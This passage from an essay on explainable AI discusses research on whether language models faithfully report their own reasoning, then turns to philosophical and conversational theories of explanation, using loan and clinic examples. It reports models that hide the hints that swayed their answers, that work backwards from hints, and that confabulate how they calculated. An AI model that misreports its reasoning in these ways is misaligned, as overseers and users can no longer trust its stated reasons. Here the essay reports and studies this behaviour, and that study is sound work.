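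Such mismatches may be common in arithmetic, because models often calculate in ways that no textbook describes. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase, and proposed that the models add by manipulating this helix. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* reports that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14, and turning 14 into February. A model that explains itself by imitating people will have few descriptions of anything like the helix to draw on.

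Chains of thought have an advantage over such later explanations, because a model can use them to reach its answer. Sometimes they are accurate. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found features for the square root of 64, an intermediate step Claude had written down. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer.

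### Whether models mention what changed their answers

Researchers can also test a model's stated reasons on a large scale without examining its internals. They ask the model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. The hint presumably caused the switch, so they can check whether the model's chain of thought includes the hint as a reason for the answer.

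Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 reasoning models, which are models trained to write long chains of thought, and 498 multiple-choice questions. The main measure was

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switched answers}}.$$

There were 10,276 switched answers for the five text hints. With another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge, the overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

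Young's experiment follows an earlier one by Chen and colleagues, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young found a much higher rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that the difference may come from more explicit hints, updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

The last of these matters a great deal. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, judged the same 10,276 chains of thought in three ways. A search for telltale phrases gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the remaining cases raised it to 82.6%, compared with 69.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 on its own. The results varied most for hints that appeal to authority or consistency:

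| What the hint told the model | Switched answers | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the correct answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
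| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The methods disagree because mentioning a hint is different from admitting that one relied on it. A model might note that a professor favours answer C, then argue for C as though the professor's opinion had played no part. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 was not supposed to. For the professor hints, the search and panel accepted 883 chains of thought that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 2 that they rejected. The choice of judge also changes which models look honest, as Qwen3.5-27B came first by one method and seventh by the other.

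Some of the switches may not have been due to the hints. In the data Young used, each model answered each question only once without a hint, so we can't tell how often a model would have changed its answer anyway. If a model would have switched without the hint, a chain of thought that left out the hint may have been accurate.

Chatbot users may also see only the final answer. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation may be that the models had little reason to discuss anything else because the instructions asked for exactly one answer.

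Models seem more likely to mention influences that look improper. They mentioned the stolen answer key far more often than the reminder of an earlier choice. Young also cites an experiment with logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If Lucie's bank had used a language model, and her file had mentioned an earlier refusal, the model might have left out that refusal's influence. She would then have received an accurate paragraph about her late payments, with no sign that the earlier refusal had been decisive.

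### People who misreport their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe people doing something very similar. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving a made-up reason.

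Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and explain them using common ideas about what usually causes such choices. In several of their experiments, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation guessed the same causes that the participants had reported. Their conclusion is close to Anthropic's explanation of why Claude describes the schoolbook method.

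The comparison gives the reasons account some support. If confabulation doesn't make human reasons worthless, it needn't make a model's reasons worthless either. The stockings experiment and the experiments with hints also support the claim that knowledge of the inside is often unnecessary, since the researchers only had to change the situation and observe what happened, without looking inside a head or a network.

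But it also weakens the first step of Cappelen and Dever's argument, which relies on people's success in explaining their own actions. If people are sometimes confidently wrong about why they acted, then the reason someone gives may not be the correct explanation, and checking it takes evidence other than the speaker's word. Counting people's choices was enough in the stockings case. The researchers who studied Claude's addition relied on evidence from inside the model, because the schoolbook method and the parallel paths give the same sum.

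Models might still have some access to their own states. Jack Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by adding the activity pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about a fifth of the trials. Nothing in the conversation mentioned the concept, so the model couldn't have done this by repeating common ideas about human thinking or by rereading its own words.

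In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers put an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually said the word was an accident. When they also inserted a pattern matching the word into the model's earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for choosing it.

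## Explanation as an answer worked out between two parties

Claude's schoolbook account of adding 36 and 59 is a good explanation of why 95 is correct but a bad explanation of how Claude got it. Pragmatic theories of explanation start from the idea that how good an explanation is depends on the question being asked. Van Fraassen (1980) argues in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions.

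### What a why-question asks

Van Fraassen identifies a why-question $Q$ with three things:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

$P_k$ is the topic, the fact that the person asks about. $X$ is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. $R$ is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason the person wants. Two questions can have the same topic but different answers. If someone asks why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, the answer might be that Eve offered him an apple. If they ask why he ate it rather than refusing it, the answer should give a motive.

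Lucie's case works the same way. In the invented formula used earlier, each late payment subtracts 30 points, each extra thousand of income adds 2, and the bank approves anyone with at least 600. Lucie earns 35,000 and has two late payments.

| Lucie's question | Answer | What would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Why was I refused rather than approved? | You have two late payments | With none, she would have scored 610 |
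| Why did I get 550 rather than 580? | You have two late payments and not one | With one, she would have scored 580 |
| Why did I get 550 rather than 540? | You earn 35,000 and not 30,000 | With 30,000, she would have scored 540 |

All three answers come from the same facts, but the bank can't substitute one for another. If it told Lucie that it had refused her because of her second late payment, she would conclude that she could have had the loan with only one. In fact, with only one she would have scored 580, and the bank would still have refused her.

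Two people can also agree on the topic and the contrast but want different kinds of reason. Van Fraassen gives the example of asking why blood circulates through the body. One answer is that the heart pumps it, and another is that the blood brings oxygen to the tissues. Lucie might likewise want to know which entries in her file led to the refusal, or what the bank hopes to achieve by refusing people like her.

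Some why-questions should be corrected rather than answered. For van Fraassen, a question arises only if the accepted background knowledge implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and doesn't rule out every relevant answer. If Lucie asked why the loan officer had given her 550 rather than 580, the bank should reply that no officer scored her. Lewis would count this reply as explanatory information, while van Fraassen would say that it denies something the question presupposed.

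Van Fraassen judges a relevant answer by how probable it is, how far it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether a better answer makes it irrelevant. He illustrates the last standard with a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men. This seems to explain why one applicant, Janet, was not admitted. But each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women applied more often to departments that admitted few people. Once we know that Janet applied to study history, her sex does not change our estimate of her chances, so the department is the better answer. Van Fraassen says he is less confident about these standards than about his analysis of the questions. The standards also depend on which part of our background knowledge we use to work out the probabilities, and he admits he can say little about how to choose it.

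The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* lists Peter Achinstein's *The Nature of Explanation* (1983) as another classic of this approach. Achinstein starts from the act of explaining, in which a speaker says something intending to make a matter understandable to an audience. Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson applied these ideas to AI in 2022 under the name explanatory pragmatism. On their view, a system is explainable only relative to an audience and a purpose. Two parties could therefore agree on every fact about SmartCredit's network and disagree about whether it is explainable, only because they differ about what explanations are for. A bank might call it explainable because applicants can find out how to qualify, while a consumer group might deny this because nobody can check for discrimination.

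### Whether anything can explain anything

If the person asking decides what is relevant, the theory may allow too much. Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, argue that without limits on relevance, almost anything can explain almost anything. In their example, the topic is that President Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the contrast class is the other days of that year, and the relevance relation is the influence of the stars. A true description of the positions of the planets then counts as a relevant answer.

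Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen did set limits, since he wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines which factors are candidates, and the person asking only selects among them according to their interests. Since astrology is not accepted science, van Fraassen can reject the question about Kennedy, just as Kitcher and Salmon do.

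Kitcher and Salmon think that if van Fraassen adds such limits, he has to accept that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting what we observe, which his philosophy of science denies. Lloyd and Anderson answer that people can find out which relations are objective only by consulting their best theories. Someone who believes in objective relevance and someone who doesn't will therefore reject the same questions and accept the same answers.

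This defence seems to work, but it makes the theory less useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a scientific explanation then becomes one that uses claims and relevance relations accepted in current science. That gives little guidance when scientists agree on the facts but disagree about whether a theory explains them. Interpretability researchers often agree about what a circuit does on its own but disagree about whether it explains the model's behaviour, and they have no settled list of relevant factors to consult.

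Lucie's bank is better off because it can test its answer. Suppose it told her that her star sign had led to the refusal, and her date of birth was in her file. The bank could change the date and run SmartCredit again. If the score stayed at 550, the answer would be wrong even if Lucie believed in astrology. Her interests determine which question she is asking, but not whether the bank's answer is true. Most older theories of explanation can accept this much dependence on interests, because the interests only specify what someone wants explained.

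### What people expect from an explanation

Van Fraassen's theory concerns what an answer is, while psychologists have studied which answers people give and accept. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy and the social sciences. He complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although experts on a model are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson.

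Miller drew four main findings from this literature. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't mention the alternative. They expect one or two causes, not a complete list, and certain biases influence which ones they pick. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities, so "most people with your record default" would be a weak answer to Lucie unless the bank also said why they default. Finally, explanations are social. People present them in a conversation or other interaction, and fit them to what they think the other person believes.

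Keenan and Sokol (2023), in *Mind the Gap!*, note that the first finding led many researchers to counterfactual explanations, whereas they largely neglected the last, people's wish for a dialogue. A counterfactual contains a contrast, but the software usually chooses it without asking. Lucie might want to know why her score was lower than last year's, but receive a letter explaining how she could have been approved.

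### Building the understanding together

A program could avoid this mistake by asking Lucie a few questions and then choosing an explanation to suit her. Katharina Rohlfing and co-authors argued in 2021 that this approach still treats the person as a passive receiver. On their account, the explainer and the explainee construct the understanding together, and what needs explaining may become clear only as they talk. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) builds on this framework as part of a research programme at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld.

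The framework has two levels. On the small scale, the partners respond to each other from moment to moment through monitoring and scaffolding. Monitoring means watching for signs of whether the other person follows, such as a nod, a puzzled look or a question. Scaffolding is temporary help with whatever someone can't yet manage alone. The term comes from research on how adults help children with tasks, but here the explainee can also scaffold by telling the explainer what is missing.

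The explainer can't observe the other person's understanding directly and has to infer it. Let $G_t$ be what the explainer wants the explainee to understand at time $t$, and $M_t$ the explainer's estimate of what the explainee understands so far. The explainer then acts on the difference between them,

$$\Delta(G_t, M_t),$$

and revises both as the conversation goes on. Rohlfing and co-authors leave open how a machine could calculate this difference.

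Suppose a clerk tells Lucie that her late payments lowered her score by 60 points. Lucie asks whether she would have got the loan with only one late payment. The clerk realises that Lucie doesn't know the threshold, and explains that her score would then have been 580, which is still too low. Lucie replies that she has only ever paid late once. This gives the bank a fact it did not have. The question changes from why SmartCredit gave her 550 to whether her file is correct, which could not have happened through a letter written in advance.

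On a larger scale, explaining is a social practice with familiar roles and steps. The linguist Miriam Morek divides it into five steps: establishing that a topic matters, settling what needs explaining, setting out the relations involved, closing the explanation, and moving on. The roles influence what people say. At a bank, the clerk is expected to know and the customer to ask, so Lucie may feel some pressure to say she has understood.

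Some of the evidence for monitoring comes from an experiment by Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych, in which one person told another how to build Lego models. Pairs made eight times as many errors when the partners could not monitor each other. The effect is large, but the instructor knew the right answer, and a misplaced brick is easy to see. A mistaken belief about a neural network is harder to see, and a system that explains itself may not have the right answer.

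The programme's later work has concentrated on what makes an explanation successful. Buschmeier and colleagues distinguish comprehension, or knowing that something is so, from enabledness, or knowing how to do something. Each can be shallow or deep. They give the example of a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles" by repeating a block of code and lowering a counter each time. A student with shallow comprehension knows that the block repeats while the counter is above zero. One with deep comprehension also notices that the program will print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, but fixing the grammar takes deep enabledness.

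Lucie might have one kind of understanding without the other. If she knows only that an income of 60,000 would get her approved, she is enabled to aim for it but comprehends very little. If she knows how her score arose from two late payments in her early twenties, she comprehends the score better but can't change those payments. Buschmeier and colleagues expect the two kinds to support each other, and add that a deep explanation can be unnecessary or even annoying. Their article is conceptual, so these distinctions are proposals about what to measure, not experimental results.

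Främling, Lim and Rohlfing (2023), in *Social Explainable AI*, report on a meeting where researchers discussed how to build systems that explain in this way. The researchers wanted these systems to use several channels, such as speech and gesture, to build explanations step by step, and to follow recognisable patterns of conversation. One talk used a video of someone explaining a board game to show how a listener's gestures and expressions can change what the speaker says next. Current systems mostly sort users into groups, such as developers and customers, and fix an explanation for each group before the conversation starts.

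### Communication without transmission

Keenan and Sokol go further by applying the theory of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that information can't pass directly from one system to another. Each system, whether a mind, a court or a company, produces its own information from what it observes.

For Luhmann, communication has three elements. Information is a selection of something to communicate, utterance is the form that someone gives it, and understanding occurs when an observer distinguishes the information from the utterance. In Lucie's case, the bank might select her late payments from everything that affected her score and present them in a letter or a chart. Lucie understands, or misunderstands, when she distinguishes what the bank is telling her from how it has presented it.

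This theory shifts attention from individuals to institutions. In response to the same letter, a court could ask whether the refusal was legal, while the bank's accountants could ask whether it saved money. Keenan and Sokol conclude that there is no one true explanation, only a range of possible selections and presentations. Communication succeeds if the recipient can accept or reject the explanation with enough confidence to carry on, even without perfectly understanding it.

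That standard is too weak by itself, because a court could confidently accept a false explanation. Keenan and Sokol seem to want to avoid this, since they warn that methods which add explanations to a finished model often can't guarantee that the explanations are correct, and may mislead people. But their warning relies on a standard of correctness that has to come from comparing the explanation with the model, not from Luhmann's three elements.

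They also doubt that a machine can be a partner in explaining. In their view, a computer doesn't understand its own operations and can only simulate communication, so its designers have to prepare for the questions people might ask. This was a fair description of most explanation software at the time. Language models have made their view less convincing, at least in practice, because they can respond sensibly to questions nobody planned for.

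### Letting the model teach

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want to use this ability. They contrast "inspective" methods, which examine a model's internals, with "agentic" ones, in which a language model helps a person understand it through conversation. An agentic method must satisfy three conditions: the model takes the initiative, for instance by offering an unrequested clarification; the conversation has many turns; and the model tracks what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the user understand it better.

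Kim and colleagues draw a comparison with a good teacher, who sets tasks slightly beyond what a student can do alone. Researchers had already taught chess grandmasters concepts extracted from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that could talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positional play, give an unfamiliar concept a new name, and introduce it gradually through puzzles. The player could ask questions along the way.

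The proposal depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues say that their approach may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes uses such as checking for hidden goals. They also suggest combining the two approaches in "open-model surgery", where researchers alter a model's internals while asking it to explain what changes. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could observe directly.

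Even a cooperative model may explain itself incorrectly. Claude gave a false account of how it adds, although nothing suggested that it meant to deceive anyone. A model that taught patiently but had no better access to its own workings would give the same false account, adapted to the student and more persuasive. Researchers would have to check what the model teaches against its internals or its behaviour, as they do with any other reason a model states.

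It would also be hard to test whether such teaching works. Every user steers the conversation differently, so two people never receive quite the same explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models to simulate some of the human turns, and testing whether people do better at a final task, such as finding a fault in a model. They also want each conversation to end with a written summary that others can check.

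### A test with loan applications

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested conversational explanation on a task much like that of Lucie's bank. In the study, 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using eleven facts about each. They first decided alone. After seeing the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time, they could change their decisions.

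One group saw only the prediction. A second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including feature attributions, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out changes to an application. Two more got the same explanations through a chat program with fixed menus. For one of these groups, the program also steered people towards the three facts they had said mattered most to their own first decision. The last group could type any question to an assistant based on GPT-4, an older language model. The assistant picked a suitable explanation and put it into words.

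The last two columns of the table cover only cases where the participant and the AI had initially disagreed:

| Group | Average minutes | Correct decisions | Final agreement with the AI | Switched when the AI was right | Kept own answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 22 | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% |
| Menu chat | 52 | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% |
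| Menu chat about own reasons | 45 | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chat | 62 | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, and all of them were less accurate than the AI alone. All four kinds of interactive explanation made people agree with the AI more, much as one-way explanations had in earlier experiments. The last column shows the clearest harm. When the AI was wrong, people who had been right at first kept their answer 57% of the time without explanations but only 11% of the time after talking to the GPT-4 assistant. That rate was also significantly lower than with the dashboard.

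He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, the feeling that one understands something better than one does. In line with this, they found that people who rated their own understanding and the explanations more highly tended to over-rely on the AI. But they didn't measure the illusion directly, and people who already trust AI might give higher ratings and follow more advice.

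The paper's evidence about understanding is weak. Its abstract says the chat improved understanding more than the dashboard did, but the tests found no significant difference between the two. On an objective measure, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations. This measure compared the three facts people named as most important with the ranking from SHAP, the feature attribution method. But people named the facts that had influenced their own decision, and someone could understand what the AI relied on and still decide on other grounds.

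A defender of joint construction could also object that this was not a fair test. The menu programs could not detect whether anyone was confused. The version that used people's own reasons came closest to adapting to them, but it only inserted those reasons into a fixed script. Even the GPT-4 assistant was designed to answer questions, not to estimate what each person understood. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a system that monitors and scaffolds well. It does count against the idea that explanations will improve decisions just because people can talk to the system that gives them. In an earlier study by Dylan Slack and co-authors, most participants preferred a conversational system called TalkToModel and performed better with it, so the effect of conversation probably depends on the task and the design.

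### Whether two-way explanation is still transfer

Several of these researchers describe explaining in terms that fit the information-transfer view. Miller calls explanations "a transfer of knowledge". Buschmeier and colleagues assume, "for theoretical convenience", that explanations can lead to knowledge transfer, although they add that two people who read the same book will not gain the same knowledge. Rohlfing and co-authors treat the transfer of knowledge as one important step in a longer exchange. Even Keenan and Sokol write of "information transferred from an ADM [automated decision-making] model to the human mind" when they argue that correct information is not sufficient.

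All of them reject the original transfer premise, that anyone who receives an accurate account understands. But a defender could adopt a weaker one, that people come to understand when information goes back and forth until the explainer has good evidence that they can use it. This describes the clerk's conversation with Lucie quite well, since the bank tells her what her late payments cost and she tells the bank that she has paid late only once.

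Van Fraassen's analysis makes the premise of a single correct explanation implausible, because people can ask several questions about an output, though each question might still have one best answer. The premise about where the explanatory information is located remains open, because a relevance relation can pick out weights, training cases or entries in a file. Kim and colleagues would let people discuss a model's internals with the model while researchers alter those internals. A conversation can therefore include information about a model's internals, but it need not.

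Joint construction, unlike two-way transfer, accounts for how the two parties arrive at the question. Lucie got several unhelpful answers before she asked which entries in her file had counted against her. The bank could not have found out at the start that she wanted to know this, because she had not yet thought of the question. She and the bank had to work it out together. But they can't negotiate how many points she lost for her late payments. Someone has to examine or test SmartCredit to find that out.

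## Explanation as something people can act on

Even when Lucie and the bank work out an explanation together, it is still something they tell each other. Pafla and colleagues focus instead on what people can do with a system. Their account, which they call embodied explainability, holds that a system is explainable to the extent that it gives people stable, public means to anticipate, check and correct what it does. This is the most complete rejection of the information-transfer view, because explaining a model then requires neither conveying information nor looking inside it.

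Suppose the bank's website let Lucie change any entry in her application and see the new score at once. If she could also get the bank to correct a wrong entry, SmartCredit would come close to being explainable in this sense, even though she would never see any of its weights.

Pafla and colleagues argue from invented examples and report no new experiment. They limit their claim to chatbots for open-ended conversation, which give people nothing lasting to inspect or edit. They accept that other explainable AI methods can help with narrower tasks and when experts use them.

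### Where the account comes from

The account combines four ideas. The first is the affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers an animal. An affordance depends on the user as well as the object, so a chair offers a seat to an adult but not to a newborn. Pafla and colleagues give the example of a hammer. Describing its wooden handle and metal head doesn't capture what makes it a hammer, since it would still be one with a plastic handle. People see it as a hammer because they have swung one or watched others do so.

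The computer scientist Paul Dourish applied a similar idea to software in *Where The Action Is*. He argued that designers shouldn't build fixed meanings into technology, because people give it meaning by using it. Pafla and colleagues also take from him a warning that when software fades into the background, people have no way to engage with the structures they may need to contest.

The third source is enactivism, a theory of mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its original version rejects the idea that minds collect and process information about a world that exists independently of them. For example, a baseball player can catch a high ball by watching it and adjusting their running speed so that it keeps moving across their view in a particular way, without calculating where it will land. On this theory, understanding a situation means being able to deal with it in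 practice, rather than having a mental picture of it.

The philosopher Paul Grice and the cognitive scientist Thom Scott-Phillips hold that people communicate by showing that they intend to. In *The origins of human communication*, Scott-Phillips (2012) describes getting a refill in a coffee shop by catching the waitress's eye and tilting his cup in a slightly stylised way. People often tilt their cups without meaning anything by it, so the waitress had to recognise that this tilt was a signal and then work out what he wanted. Scott-Phillips calls this ostensive communication and contrasts it with the code model, in which a receiver only has to decode a message.

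### A points score and a chatbot

In their main example, an urgent-care clinic has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. It uses the score

$$s = 1.0\,E + 1.0\,T + 0.5\,A - 1.0\,N$$

where each letter is 1 or 0. $E$ is 1 if the ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, is abnormal. $T$ is 1 if the patient's blood contains too much troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. $A$ is 1 if the patient is over 65, and $N$ is 1 if the pain clearly has some other cause. The clinic fast-tracks anyone who scores at least 2. Real emergency departments use similar rules. The HEART score, which *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* describes, gives 0 to 2 points each for a patient's history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin.

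A nurse, Priya, enters a patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG, whose troponin result hasn't arrived. The score is 1.5, so the patient has to wait. When the result comes back high, she changes that one entry and the score rises to 2.5. Dana, the doctor, asks why the patient is now on the fast track, and Priya answers that the ECG is abnormal and the troponin is high. Anyone at the clinic can check her answer by working out what any other single change would do:

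| Change to the patient's record | New score | Fast track? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 1.5 | No |
| Normal troponin | 1.5 | No |
| Aged 65 or under | 2.0 | Yes |
| Clear non-cardiac cause | 1.5 | No |

Priya was right to leave out the patient's age, because the other two facts are enough.

The clinic later adds a chatbot. Given the same facts, it recommends the fast track and mentions the patient's age and ECG. Dana asks what would change its recommendation, and it replies that a normal troponin result and a less worrying ECG could. When she asks what would happen if only the troponin changed, it says that this depends on the overall picture, but that it would still lean towards the fast track. Pafla and colleagues object that nothing binds the chatbot to this answer. The answer may be true, but Dana can't rely on it as she can on the score.

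The comparison supports the embodied account less than it seems to, because the information-transfer view also implies that the score is explainable. The score's internals are four numbers and a threshold, and the staff know all of them. A better test would be a system with dependable controls and hidden internals, such as SmartCredit with the tool on the bank's website. That system would be largely explainable on the embodied account but not on the information-transfer view.

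Dependable structure also doesn't guarantee good decisions. In the apartment experiments, people who could see exactly how the model worked still didn't make better decisions. But they judged a fixed set of apartments, and making their own changes might have helped them more.

### Whether chatbots can answer Dana's question

Dana's conversation is invented, but Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) put her question to seven real language models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They gave the models simple tasks, such as predicting heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. They asked for a prediction on every possible combination of these facts, so they knew exactly where each model's answer changed. They then asked each model to alter a case so that the model's own prediction would change.

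The models usually succeeded, but only by making larger changes than necessary. When the model o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models mostly changed too little. In the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any task.

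*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with text. Each model was asked to edit a passage, such as a film review, so that the model itself would classify it differently. The largest models tested succeeded about 87% to 94% of the time, and the smallest did far worse. These results are still consistent with what Mayne and colleagues found, because a model can change its classification of a review by replacing "dull" with "engaging" without being able to identify exactly where that classification changes, whereas Dana needs to know about one specific change.

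In *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, Heston and Hwang (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 against a clinical score for the probability of a blood clot in the lungs. They asked how many points each of nine findings should count for, without naming the score, and the model gave the published points exactly in all 20 attempts. They then asked it to classify all 384 possible patients as having a low, intermediate or high probability of a clot. Its classifications matched the score's for 42% of patients when the descriptions listed both present and absent findings, and for 63% when they listed only those present.

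Nobody had told the model to apply the score, so an answer that differed from the score was not necessarily a mistake. But the model's answers were also inconsistent. About a quarter of the patients changed category when the researchers repeated the same question. In 2% to 3% of the relevant comparisons, a patient with an additional risk factor got a lower category. A clinician who had read the model's correct list of points would not have expected either result.

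*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), however, found that people predicted a language model's answers to altered questions better if they had read its explanations. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

Designers can also give a language model a dependable structure. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* tested systems in which a model only extracts facts from a patient's records and a fixed rule computes the risk score. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with experts, these systems averaged 0.78, compared with 0.32 for language models alone and 0.31 for the treating doctors. Staff can check each extracted fact against the records and then follow the calculation. Pafla and colleagues' criticism does not cover designs of this kind, which they regard as promising.

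### The queue

In the second example, Kai takes ticket 18 in a clinic waiting room and sits down. The screen calls 7 and 9, and then 31, 27 and 44. People there ask whether the screen is broken. Some go to the desk to argue, and others stand near the entrance to avoid missing their turn.

An AI assistant then displays a message that it has put urgent cases first. It lists reasons such as stronger symptoms and higher risk, but the arguing continues. Mae, the senior clerk, tells everyone that there has been a bus accident, so the next two calls will also be emergencies, and after that the clinic will return to ticket order. She shows people a banner that will appear whenever an emergency goes first, along with the number that comes next. She asks anyone who gets worse to come to the desk. Number 10 appears on the screen, and people sit down again.

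Pafla and colleagues point out that the same jumps in the numbers could have meant an emergency, a fault, favouritism or a new policy. The assistant's list didn't settle which of these interpretations people should act on. Mae's announcement was ostensive because she made it obvious to the whole room that she was telling them what was going on and what to do. Pafla and colleagues compare the queue to a wave in a football stadium, which exists only while spectators keep standing up and sitting down in turn. A queue likewise exists only while people act as if they are in one, so Mae's explanation of the queue helped to restore it.

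### Whether Mae just gave better information

The obvious objection is that Mae succeeded because she told people more of what they wanted to know. Their complaints contained three questions:

| Question | The assistant's answer | Mae's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do the ticket numbers still count? | Serious illness comes first | Yes, after two more calls |
| How many exceptions will there be? | None | Two more |
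| Who decides what is serious? | None | None, but anyone who gets worse can ask for another assessment |

Pafla and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that the assistant may only have needed more context, such as a video of the waiting room and news of the accident. They grant that it could then have said much the same as Mae, which might have restored the queue if people were paying attention to the screen. But they think context helps only to the extent that it lets a system take part in the situation as Mae does. In their view, giving language models more text only teaches them what someone like Mae would say, and the models would still not be accountable for what happened next.

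If Mae's words would have worked on a screen, then much of her success came from the information they gave people. The bus accident is part of the causal history of the delay, so this is information in Lewis's sense, though it isn't about the assistant's internals. The example is therefore better evidence against location than against the idea that explaining means informing.

But accountability explains something that information alone can't. When Mae said that the clinic would return to ticket order, she committed it to doing so. An assistant could have predicted the same thing from the same facts, but patients couldn't have held anyone to that prediction. Wachter and colleagues made a similar point about loans when they proposed treating a counterfactual as a promise. Still, a promise can calm only people who have heard it and believe it, so Mae also had to inform the patients.

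The story can't show how much each factor contributed, because the content, the speaker and her authority all changed at once. An experimenter could separate them by putting Mae's words on the screen in one waiting room and having a clerk read out the assistant's list in another.

The theory of ostensive communication also keeps a role for information. Scott-Phillips says in his summary for the International Cognition and Culture Institute's *'Speaking Our Minds' Book Club* (2015) that ostensive communication involves two intentions. The speaker intends to make apparent both that they are communicating and what they are communicating. The second is an intention to inform.

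In the same book club, Greg Bryant went further in *Inferential communication and information theory* and doubted that ostension is a real alternative to coding. Shannon's theory doesn't specify how a signal must relate to its content, so it can also describe a listener who becomes less uncertain by working out what someone means. Scott-Phillips replied that no code links the gesture of sticking out one's tongue to the thought that some people are idiots. Another participant, Olivier Morin, thought one could measure information in Shannon's way without accepting the code model. That seems right, so refuting the code model doesn't refute the claim that explanations convey information.

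The account's sources are also in tension. Scott-Phillips argues that ostensive communication requires people to work out what others believe about what others believe. Pafla and colleagues object to treating communication as inferring what is in someone's head. They could side with Tad Zawidzki, who also thinks pure code theories are hopeless but argues in *Communication without Metapsychology* that communication doesn't require this kind of reasoning about minds. But then they would need a different theory of how Mae's audience understood her.

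### Acting well on a false belief

Suppose a software fault had made the numbers jump, and Mae had wrongly blamed the accident. People would have sat down just as readily and the queue would have worked again, but everyone in it would have been wrong about why it broke down.

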